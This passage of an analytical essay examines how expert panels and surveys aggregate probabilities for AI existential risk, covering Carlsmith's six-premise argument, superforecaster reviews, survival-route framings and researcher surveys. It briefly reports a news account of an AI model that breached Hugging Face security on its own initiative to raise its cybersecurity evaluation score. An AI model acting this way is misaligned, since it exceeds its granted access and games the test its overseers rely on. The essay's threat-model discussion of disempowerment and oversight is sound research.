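The second fall, from four supporters to one, happens because moderate doubts about each of the six premises compound, not because the reviewers disagree. Levinstein, Lifland and Nanda accept every premise but put the conclusion at 12%, 30% and 9% respectively. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to only 44%, but he counts as accepting the conclusion because he stated 65%. If the count used the product of each reviewer's answers instead, nobody would accept the conclusion.

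Discussion might reduce the first fall by persuading Tarsney or Anonymous 1 about the premise they reject. But the second fall would remain even if discussion led all nine reviewers to share Lifland's numbers. The first fall is enough on its own to defeat the conclusion, because even if everyone who accepted all six premises had accepted the conclusion, it would have lost by five votes to four.

### What a tie at 50% can do

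The premise-based vote accepts the conclusion only if a probability of exactly 50% counts as accepting a premise. Levinstein and Tarsney both gave disempowerment 50%. If acceptance requires more than 50%, support for this premise drops from six votes to four, and the premise-based vote rejects the conclusion, as the conclusion-based vote does. The other five premises keep their majorities, two of them by only five votes to four, and the number of reviewers who accept all six premises falls to two.

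The wording of the question matters in the same way. Suppose the panel asks whether power-seeking AI would stop short of disempowering humanity, again counting 50% as a yes. Five of the nine reviewers then accept that it would stop short, and six accept that it would not, because the two who wrote 50% are counted in both groups. A reviewer who writes 50% may simply not know, so a panel that turns rough probabilities into votes should at least check whether moving the threshold slightly changes the verdict.

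### One panel, four probabilities

The panel could avoid thresholds by pooling its probabilities, either for each premise or for the conclusion. The following results are new calculations from the nine reviewers' answers, not figures that Carlsmith or the reviewers reported:

| | Combine each premise, then multiply | Combine the stated conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6% | 14% |
| Median | 10% | 3.5% |

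The mean answers on the six premises are 62, 67, 52, 58, 53 and 84%, and their product is 5.6%. The medians are 65, 80, 65, 63, 50 and 90%, and their product is 9.6%. Aggregating the premises therefore gives a lower figure than aggregating the conclusions when we use means, but a higher one when we use medians.

The means differ mainly because reviewers who are pessimistic about one premise tend to be pessimistic about the others, and this positive covariance makes the average of the products exceed the product of the averages. Kokotajlo and Lifland give above-average probabilities for all six premises, and their conclusions account for more than three quarters of the panel's mean. Garfinkel gives below-average probabilities for five. Averaging each premise separately discards this correlation. Part of the difference also comes from Kokotajlo stating a conclusion of 65% when his answers on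 the premises multiply to 44%. If every reviewer's conclusion were the product of their premise probabilities, the mean conclusion would be 11%.

Medians reverse the order because a median doesn't depend on how low the low answers are. Anonymous 1 gave above-median probabilities for timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, but only 10% for high-impact failures. Replacing that one answer with the median of 63% would raise the reviewer's conclusion from 2% to about 14%. But the panel's median for that premise would still be 63% if Anonymous 1 had written 60%.

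Other reviewers gave their lowest answers to different premises. For example, Garfinkel gave 15% for alignment difficulty, and Aschenbrenner gave 20% for disempowerment. The median for each premise is higher than these low answers, so multiplying the medians gives the conclusion of an imaginary reviewer with no strong doubts about any premise. Five of the nine actual reviewers put the conclusion at 3.5% or less. The median conclusion is therefore in this low group, while the two high answers pull up the mean.

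Pooling whole arguments also changes how much each reviewer counts at the later steps. Suppose the panel multiplies each reviewer's answers together and averages the nine products with equal weights. At the fifth premise, disempowerment, Kokotajlo and Lifland together have 59% of the weight, because they think it much more likely than the others do that the first four premises all hold. The pooled probability of disempowerment, given the earlier premises, is 74%, while the simple average of the nine answers is 53%. Which figure is better depends, as before, on whether the reviewers hold rival views of the whole subject or have expertise on different steps.

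Removing a single reviewer, Kokotajlo, lowers the mean conclusion from 14% to 7%. The three reviewers whom the table leaves out gave conclusions of less than 0.001%, 2% and at least 77%. Including them raises the mean from 14% to about 17% and lowers the median to just under 3%.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that means mislead when conditional probabilities are uncertain over several orders of magnitude. His model gives a best estimate of about 1.6%, and by his analysis the risk is more likely than not below 3%. The reviewers' conclusions do span several orders of magnitude, since Kokotajlo's estimate is more than three million times Thorstad's.

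But the median is a poor guide to how much precaution is worth taking. Someone who thinks Kokotajlo and Thorstad are equally likely to be right should act as if the risk were about 32%, the average of Kokotajlo's 65% and Thorstad's near-zero estimate. The median describes what a typical reviewer believes, but to decide how much to spend on prevention, she would need the mean or a weighted mean of the reviewers' estimates.

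### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They first answered separately, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform and could revise their forecasts. The medians of their final answers, from May 2023, differ from Carlsmith's in an unexpected way:

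| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their medians give the first three premises a joint probability of 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three premises, given the first three, their medians imply a probability of 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Comparing only the totals would hide that the superforecasters thought dangerous systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, and that they reached a lower total because they expected people to contain the damage.

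Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely an ethical question about whether a future under AI control would be bad, and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it than on the others. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their probabilities only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the difference between their result and his remains.

This panel has no discursive dilemma. Its medians for the last three premises are below 50%, so it would reject the conclusion under either procedure. But the superforecasters' median stated probability for the conclusion is five times the product of their median premise probabilities, whereas the reviewers' was lower than the product of theirs. The medians alone don't show whether individual forecasters stated a higher probability than their own premises implied, or whether the difference arose only when Good Judgment took the medians.

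In answer to a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that AGI outside human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The 6% assumes that AGI arrives, allows another 130 years for the catastrophe, and does not require events to follow Carlsmith's premises, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference between 1% and 6% to the number of steps. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, which is much closer to 1% but still covers the longer period.

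### Do many steps push the estimate down?

Several reviewers thought that the argument's form was itself a source of error. In *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*, Soares (2021), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but considered that number "much too low". Soares, the reviewer who stated at least 77%, compressed the six premises into three, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. The forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland had similar worries about the six-step form.

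One part of the objection, which critics call the *multiple-stage fallacy*, is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities because these can seem overconfident. Someone who never goes above 90% on a premise cannot put a six-premise conclusion above 53%, whatever the evidence, but can put a three-premise conclusion at 73%. If the right probability for each of the six premises were 98%, the conclusion would be 89% likely.

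It is also hard to fully imagine that all the earlier premises are true. Kokotajlo observed that much of the optimism about AI depends on *warning shots*, smaller accidents that would alert people in time, and that there are many ways suitable ones could fail to occur. Suppose there is an even chance of good warnings. With them, high-impact failures have a probability of 30%, and so does disempowerment if such failures occur. Without them, both probabilities are 90%. Overall, high-impact failures are 60% likely. But if they happen, the warnings probably never came, so the chance of disempowerment is then 75%. A reviewer who forgets this adjustment might write 60% for both steps, which gives 36% for the two together instead of the correct 45%.

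Soares and Lifland also questioned whether to treat catastrophe as the outcome with many requirements. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires all six premises to hold, and humanity is safe from this particular danger if any of them fails. Soares thought that survival was the outcome with many requirements. Lifland compared the problem to a board game, in which a good player looks for positions from which she can expect to win. For AI, such a position would be a stable state in which nobody builds a system that takes over. He thought that asking about each step towards catastrophe led people to picture one dangerous system and forget how many developers there might be. If 20 developers each have a 95% chance of never deploying such a system, and their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them ever deploys one is only 36%.

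The two framings are logically equivalent, so a person with consistent probabilities gets the same answer both ways. In practice, people's answers differ because each framing brings different details to mind. Someone who judges the premise about high-impact failures by imagining one careful company will give it a lower probability than someone who imagines every company having to be careful for decades.

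Carlsmith had discussed the possible biases in his report. His main reply was that combining steps is also risky, because a claim that looks simple may hide several things that all have to happen. In an appendix he tried a version with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, again giving about 5% overall. He also reworded the argument as one about avoiding catastrophe. He admitted that this was a weak test, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

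The conclusion can be true even if some premises are false, for example if developers build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore accepts that his figure is a lower bound. In *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a forum discussion of the report, he estimated that such scenarios made up no more than half of the risk. If so, including them would at most double his figure, from 5% to 10%, still far below 77%.

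Carlsmith thought Lifland's proposal to start from good outcomes was too broad, because a forecaster would then have to consider human misuse of AI and every other threat to a good future. Lifland answered that the forecaster could ask only which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

In the forum discussion, Carlsmith also predicted that his critics would turn out to disagree with his premises more than with his method. The reviewers' numbers partly support this. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, more than eight times Carlsmith's 5%, while his stated estimate of 65% is only one and a half times that product. Lifland's answers multiply to exactly his stated 30%. He estimated the risk from AI as a whole at 35 to 40%, so scenarios outside the six premises added only 5 to 10 points.

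This does not refute the objection, because the same biases could already have lowered the answers on each premise. We also cannot use the table of reviewers to test whether people give higher probabilities when they judge the conclusion directly. Every stated conclusion except Kokotajlo's is so close to the product of the reviewer's own probabilities for the premises that the reviewers probably multiplied their answers. A proper test would ask one group only for the conclusion and another only for the premises.

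Other participants pointed to errors in the opposite direction. One with forecasting experience wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen, and that going through the required steps corrects for this. He added that listing several routes to an outcome, each not too improbable, can make the outcome seem more likely than it is. Another suggested looking for common causes. If several steps depend on the same people's skill and effort, it is better to estimate those first than to treat each step as a separate question.

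When a panel votes on each premise, by contrast, extra steps make the conclusion easier to accept. A panel that adopted Soares's framing and voted on a list of things that must all go right would therefore be more likely to conclude that humanity is safe, even though the same framing raises the estimated risk when people multiply probabilities.

### Dividing the question by routes to survival

A more recent argument starts from survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then identify four ways in which one of these premises could fail:

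| Route to survival | What happens |
|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make it so |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity |
| Oversight | People can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity |

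One reason for starting here is the burden of proof. Any detailed story of destruction sounds speculative, and sceptics can criticise it without saying how humanity would survive. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the survival stories are open to similar doubts. For example, a ban would require the whole world to cooperate even though each country would gain from continuing to develop AI, and oversight would have to stay almost perfect for thousands of years.

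The probability of destruction is the probability that the first route fails, times the probability that the second fails if the first has, and so on through all four. If each route has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each route a 10% chance gets 66%, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%. Their probabilities of failure differ by a factor of nine for each route, but their probabilities of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561.

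Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus happens must still give more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds if neither does, to keep the risk below 5%.

Although this argument is about survival, it does not have the structure that Soares wanted. Humanity survives if any one of the four routes works, so destruction is still the outcome that requires several things to happen. The difference is that people now judge whether each route to survival would work, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers judged whether each step towards disaster would occur.

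According to Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, an argument built from steps to catastrophe gives a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because it can miss other ways for catastrophe to occur. A list of routes to survival gives an upper bound, because it can miss other ways to survive, such as a world in which many powerful systems hold each other in check even though humans control none of them. Dung recommends using both methods. If someone's lower bound is higher than her upper bound, at least one of her estimates must be wrong.

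In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method in principle gives an upper bound on the risk, and are willing to add a world of many competing systems as a fifth route to survival. They doubt they have overestimated the risk by much, since their list covers most of the plausible ways to survive. If a fifth route had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, a risk of 6.25% would fall to 5%.

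Carlsmith's 5% and this 6.25% measure different things, however, so they can't be treated as the two ends of a range. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. They also count it as survival if AI systems hold political control but leave people free in their personal lives, an outcome that Carlsmith could count as a catastrophe. The bounds also hold only if the probabilities behind them are right. If reviewers assign too high a probability to the steps to catastrophe, the product can exceed the true risk even though the argument omits some scenarios.

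A panel that votes on each route separately can run into the disjunctive form of the dilemma. Suppose each of five experts gives one route a 90% chance of success and each of the others 10%. Two favour alignment, one a technical plateau, one a cultural plateau and one oversight. The panel rejects alignment by three votes to two and every other route by four to one. Under a premise-based vote, the panel therefore concludes that AI will destroy humanity, although each expert puts the probability of that at only 7%.

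Now suppose the same five experts vote on the two original premises instead. The three who favour alignment or oversight accept that AI will become extremely powerful, so the first premise passes three to two. They deny that such systems would destroy humanity, so the second fails three to two. The panel now concludes that humanity will survive, and the only change is that the ballot has two questions instead of four.

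If the experts average their probabilities on each question and multiply the averages, how the argument is divided matters less. The four routes give a 24% chance of destruction and the two premises give 20%, both still far above the 7% that every expert assigns.

The result for Carlsmith's reviewers also depends on how the argument is divided into premises. His first two premises are roughly about whether anyone will have the means and the motive to build dangerous systems, and the other four are about what happens next. Suppose the panel merges the premises into those two questions and multiplies each reviewer's probabilities within each part. Kokotajlo and Lifland then give both parts at least 50%, while the other seven reviewers give both parts less. Both merged premises fail by seven votes to two, although all six original premises passed.

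## What surveys of AI researchers can and cannot show

Carlsmith's reviewers published all their answers, so readers can count how many accepted his whole argument. Surveys reach far more researchers but usually report only the share who agree with each statement. Those percentages show which claims are popular, but not how many researchers accept a whole chain of claims. Researchers' answers about what worries them most, or what governments should do, also don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

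### A survey about premises

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of AI risk. Field drew nine statements from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, and 111 people rated how far they agreed with them. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives seven of the statements, with average ratings from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

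| Statement | Share agreeing | Academics' average | AI safety researchers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.4 | 3.7 |
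| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Even in a random sample of 111, the 51% would have a margin of error of about nine points, too wide to show that most AI researchers expect self-preservation drives to emerge. The low response rate is a bigger problem. If everyone who didn't reply held the same view, the share among everyone emailed could be as low as about 5% or as high as about 95%. Neither extreme is likely, but Field suspects that experts interested in AI safety were more willing to answer than sceptics were, which would mean the survey overstates how worried researchers were.

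The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that someone could always turn them off, and that others exaggerated the risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect self-preservation drives and to think researchers should be concerned.

These clusters are tendencies, and many respondents mixed the two views. For example, agreement that AGI is too far away to worry about correlated at 0.33 with agreement that the risks are overstated, so either answer accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. With clusters this loose, different people could reject different premises, as in the discursive dilemma.

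Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety research. One idea from that research is "instrumental convergence", which holds that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Of the participants familiar with it, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments rather than disagreement with them. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, which would produce the same pattern. When Field gave participants a short passage about AI to read, their views barely changed, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

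AI progress has made some of these answers out of date. The 42% who thought AGI was too far away to worry about, and the many who doubted that existing methods could produce it, were judging much weaker systems than today's. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI will not be able to do soon.

The view that AI systems will be tools without goals of their own has also become harder to defend. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that an AI model, on its own initiative, breached security at the company Hugging Face to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The model was pursuing a high score on a test that people had set, so the incident does not show a drive for self-preservation. It also does not settle whether people can always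 turn off a misbehaving system.

### Premises, conclusions, priorities and policies

Newer surveys seem to disagree with one another about how worried researchers are, largely because they ask about different things.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. The answers date from June and July 2024. About 7.6% of the researchers invited started the survey, and the final dataset of 4,260 people represents about 4% of those invited.

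The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One answer could fall into up to three categories, so merging these four with existential risk would give a total between 4% and 12%. The top of that range is higher than the figure for malicious use, but one could just as well merge malicious use with misuse, which would give up to 20.5%. The ranking of worries depends on how finely the categories divide them, much as the result of a vote on premises depends on how the argument is divided.

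Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found what looks like the opposite. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, they had invited 182 people, whom they found through papers on self-improving AI, related workshops and personal contacts. The result therefore describes people who had already thought about the subject, not AI researchers in general.

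*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Slowing and stopping are different policies, and neither necessarily has majority support on its own. For example, if 40% wanted to slow development and 15% wanted to stop it, the combined figure would be 55%.

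*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an older survey, from 2023, in which 2,778 researchers judged the conclusion itself. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of them put the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear an AI apocalypse. If others declined for the same reason, sceptics are under-represented.

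| Question | Result | What respondents judged |
|---|---|---|
| Will self-preservation drives emerge? (Field) | 51% agree | A premise |
| How likely is extinction or severe disempowerment? (Scientific American) | Half say 5% or more | The conclusion |
| What one thing worries you most? (O'Donovan and colleagues) | 3.4% say existential risk | A priority |
| Which AI risks are most severe and urgent? (Field and colleagues) | 20 of 25 include automated AI research | A priority |
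| Should development slow down or stop? (Sandle) | More than half say yes | A policy |

One person can give answers that seem to conflict without contradicting herself. Suppose a researcher gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance. If a panel asked her to vote on whether it will happen, she would say no. She might name misinformation as her main worry because she sees it every day. She could still favour slowing down, since 10% is far more risk than she would accept from any other technology. A colleague who puts the chance at 40% might oppose a slowdown because he expects less careful developers to take the lead.

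*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a similar combination in the 2023 survey. About 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, yet 70% of those asked about research priorities wanted more emphasis on AI safety. These views are compatible, because someone can think the public is worried about the wrong risks and still want researchers to work harder on others.

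O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), yet also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. AI company leaders can be in a similar position. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), they warn that the race is dangerous but say they cannot safely slow down on their own, and want governments and other outside institutions to impose restraint.

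Support for an AI slowdown also depends on beliefs about the policy, such as that it would reduce the danger, that other countries would take part, and that the benefits would outweigh the harms of delay. Someone who believes that AI is very dangerous can reject one of these and so oppose a slowdown. Others may support a slowdown because they fear job losses, and have no view on extinction. So a majority for slowing down is weak evidence that a majority expects a catastrophe.

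Some survey questions combine probability and policy. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 61% put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. Respondents could give that answer because they thought a catastrophe was likely, or because they thought it unlikely but would tolerate very little risk. Vague wording can also hide differences in probability estimates. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), 36% of the NLP researchers surveyed agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. One respondent may call something plausible at 2% and another only at 30%.

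Percentages can sometimes prove that some people hold two views at once. In Field's survey, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. These add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

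### How the same percentages can hide different views

Now imagine two surveys of 100 researchers about an argument with three premises: AI will surpass people at research, it will develop a drive to preserve itself, and people will be unable to turn it off. Anyone who accepts all three also accepts the conclusion that people will lose control of AI, and nobody else does. The numbers are invented:

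| Which premises a respondent accepts | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 60 | 0 |
| Research and self-preservation only | 0 | 30 |
| Research and no off switch only | 0 | 30 |
| Self-preservation and no off switch only | 0 | 30 |
| None | 40 | 10 |
| **Total accepting the premise about research** | 60 | 60 |
| **Total accepting the premise about self-preservation** | 60 | 60 |
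| **Total accepting the premise about the off switch** | 60 | 60 |
| **Total accepting the conclusion** | 60 | 0 |

A newspaper that reported only the percentages for each premise would print the same story about both surveys, even though most respondents in the first expect people to lose control of AI and nobody in the second does. Readers could tell the surveys apart only if they saw each respondent's answers or the results of a separate question about the conclusion.

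Field's published percentages allow almost as wide a range for the share who accept all the premises. We can count everyone who did not agree that AIs will be tools without goals as accepting that they will have goals, and everyone who did not agree that we can always turn them off as accepting that we sometimes can't. This is generous, because it counts neutral answers as acceptance. The premises about goals, self-preservation and the off switch then have 63%, 51% and 65% support, so each would pass a majority vote. By the overlap bound, the share who accept all three could be anything from zero to 51%.

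Correlations between pairs of answers narrow the range of possible values for the share of respondents who accept every premise, but may not determine it. Suppose half of the respondents accept each of three premises, and their answers on any two premises are uncorrelated. These figures are consistent with each respondent accepting either exactly two premises or none, in which case nobody accepts all three. They are also consistent with each respondent accepting either one premise or all three, in which case a quarter accept all three.

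### Where sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree

A more intensive method is to bring people who disagree together and ask which premises separate them. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with 11 AI experts who were worried about the risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. Their median forecasts were:

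| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the discussions | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI to human numbers or well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |

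The groups agreed that powerful AI was coming, so that premise explains none of the gap. If a catastrophe by 2100 requires powerful AI by then, dividing each group's forecast for catastrophe by its forecast for powerful AI gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought a catastrophe would be given such AI. The result is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, or about 170 times as high.

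Rosenberg and colleagues traced the gap to four disagreements. The groups differed on how long it would take for AI to far surpass humans at everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. Moderate disagreements about four premises could produce a gap this large when the probabilities are multiplied, for instance if the concerned group gave each premise a probability of about 69% and the sceptics gave each about 19%.

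This also helps explain why the participants couldn't find a single piece of evidence that would bring them together, since settling one premise leaves the others in dispute. They looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

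The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Theoretical arguments seldom persuaded the sceptics, who said real demonstrations would change their minds. More capable AI systems have since made such demonstrations easier to look for, so the 2023 forecasts are a better guide to where people disagreed than to what either group would say now.

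The sceptics generally distrusted arguments with many steps, whatever their premises, so votes on the premises would not reveal this doubt. A commenter on the study replied that the sceptics could rely on history because nothing like an AI catastrophe had ever happened, whereas anyone who expected a break with the past had to explain how it would happen. On this view, the concerned group used long arguments because its position required them, not because it trusted such arguments more in general.

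Rosenberg and colleagues could not say how participants would react if several cruxes turned out the same way, because they did not know how closely the answers to the cruxes were connected. Like the surveys, the study has forecasts for each question but none for combinations of answers.

### What a panel could publish

A panel can avoid most of these ambiguities with little effort, because it already has its members' answers. Along with the votes on each premise, it could publish a separate vote on the conclusion and the number of members who accept every premise. In the second invented survey, adding the sentence "No respondent accepted all three premises" would be enough.

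It would also help to report how many respondents reject each premise while accepting all the others, since the vote totals for each premise don't show this. In the second survey, that number is 30 for each premise, so even evidence that persuaded everyone about the off switch would win over only 30 of the 100 respondents. If all the opponents had rejected the same premise, evidence about that premise could have changed the whole result.

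Readers also need the exact wording of the premises, the rule that connects them to the conclusion, and an explanation of who divided the argument this way and why. The panel should count neutral answers separately. If it also votes on priorities or policies, it should label those votes as such, so that nobody reads support for a slowdown as a forecast.

Publishing each member's full set of answers is most informative, because readers can then check every other figure. If members give probabilities, the published data should include their answers on the premises and their stated probability for the conclusion. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its standing panel of AI experts and forecasters, shows one use of such data. The researchers calculated, for each respondent, the share of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century that comes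 from AI. They then took the median share, which was 67% for experts if AI progresses rapidly and about 30% if it progresses slowly. Dividing the median AI risk by the median total risk would not generally give the same answer.

However, individual answers can identify people even without names. Six yes-or-no questions have 64 possible combinations of answers, so many members of a 20-person panel could give a unique combination. A colleague who knows how someone voted on two or three questions could then work out the rest. Members who fear this may not vote honestly. A small panel could instead publish the number who accept all the premises and the number who reject only one, which reveals much less about any individual.

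### One agreed statement or a visible split

Some groups of experts publish a single statement that everyone can sign. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories could agree on this request without agreeing on an argument for it. Dawn Song pointed to AI agents that can find and exploit flaws in real software, while Laura Weidinger objected to a race without assurances about governance, safety or the public interest.

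A statement like this can support coordination in ways that a table of votes can't. Each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone, so it matters whether people at rival companies would support a joint effort. John Schulman, who signed the statement, wrote that it helps make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. A government can also act more easily on one clear request than on a spread of opinions.

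A list of signatures leaves out the people who declined to sign, and the wording has to be mild enough for everyone on the list to accept. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the ability to slow down but does not say when anyone should use it. It also does not give a probability of disaster, which the signatories might never have agreed on.

Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, by contrast, don't have to agree on anything. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if it progressed rapidly, and 2% if it progressed slowly. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The report also describes the members' reasons. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective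 measures before so many people died.

That disagreement is useful to governments because events could help settle it. If a serious AI accident happens and governments do little in response, anyone whose low forecast assumed they would act on such warnings should raise it. A joint declaration that the risk is serious would have hidden the optimists' premise. But the medians alone don't show how divided the panel is.

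Joint statements can also suggest more agreement than exists. Field and colleagues contrast their interviews with a declaration by scientists in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Most of the 25 researchers they interviewed thought automated AI research was among the gravest risks, but they were split on whether such red lines were a good idea. Almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent. A panel of these researchers could have issued a strong joint statement on transparency, but on red lines it would have served readers better by publishing both sides' reasons.

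A panel can agree on a request and also publish the votes on the premises behind it, provided that members record their own answers before they start negotiating the wording. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking experts in the United States and China which AI risks they see and which remedies they find most promising. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but perhaps also some unexpected common ground. Percentages for each question could miss that common ground. If experts in the two countries fear different dangers but support the same safety test, their full answers would show that people who disagree about why the test is needed still support it.
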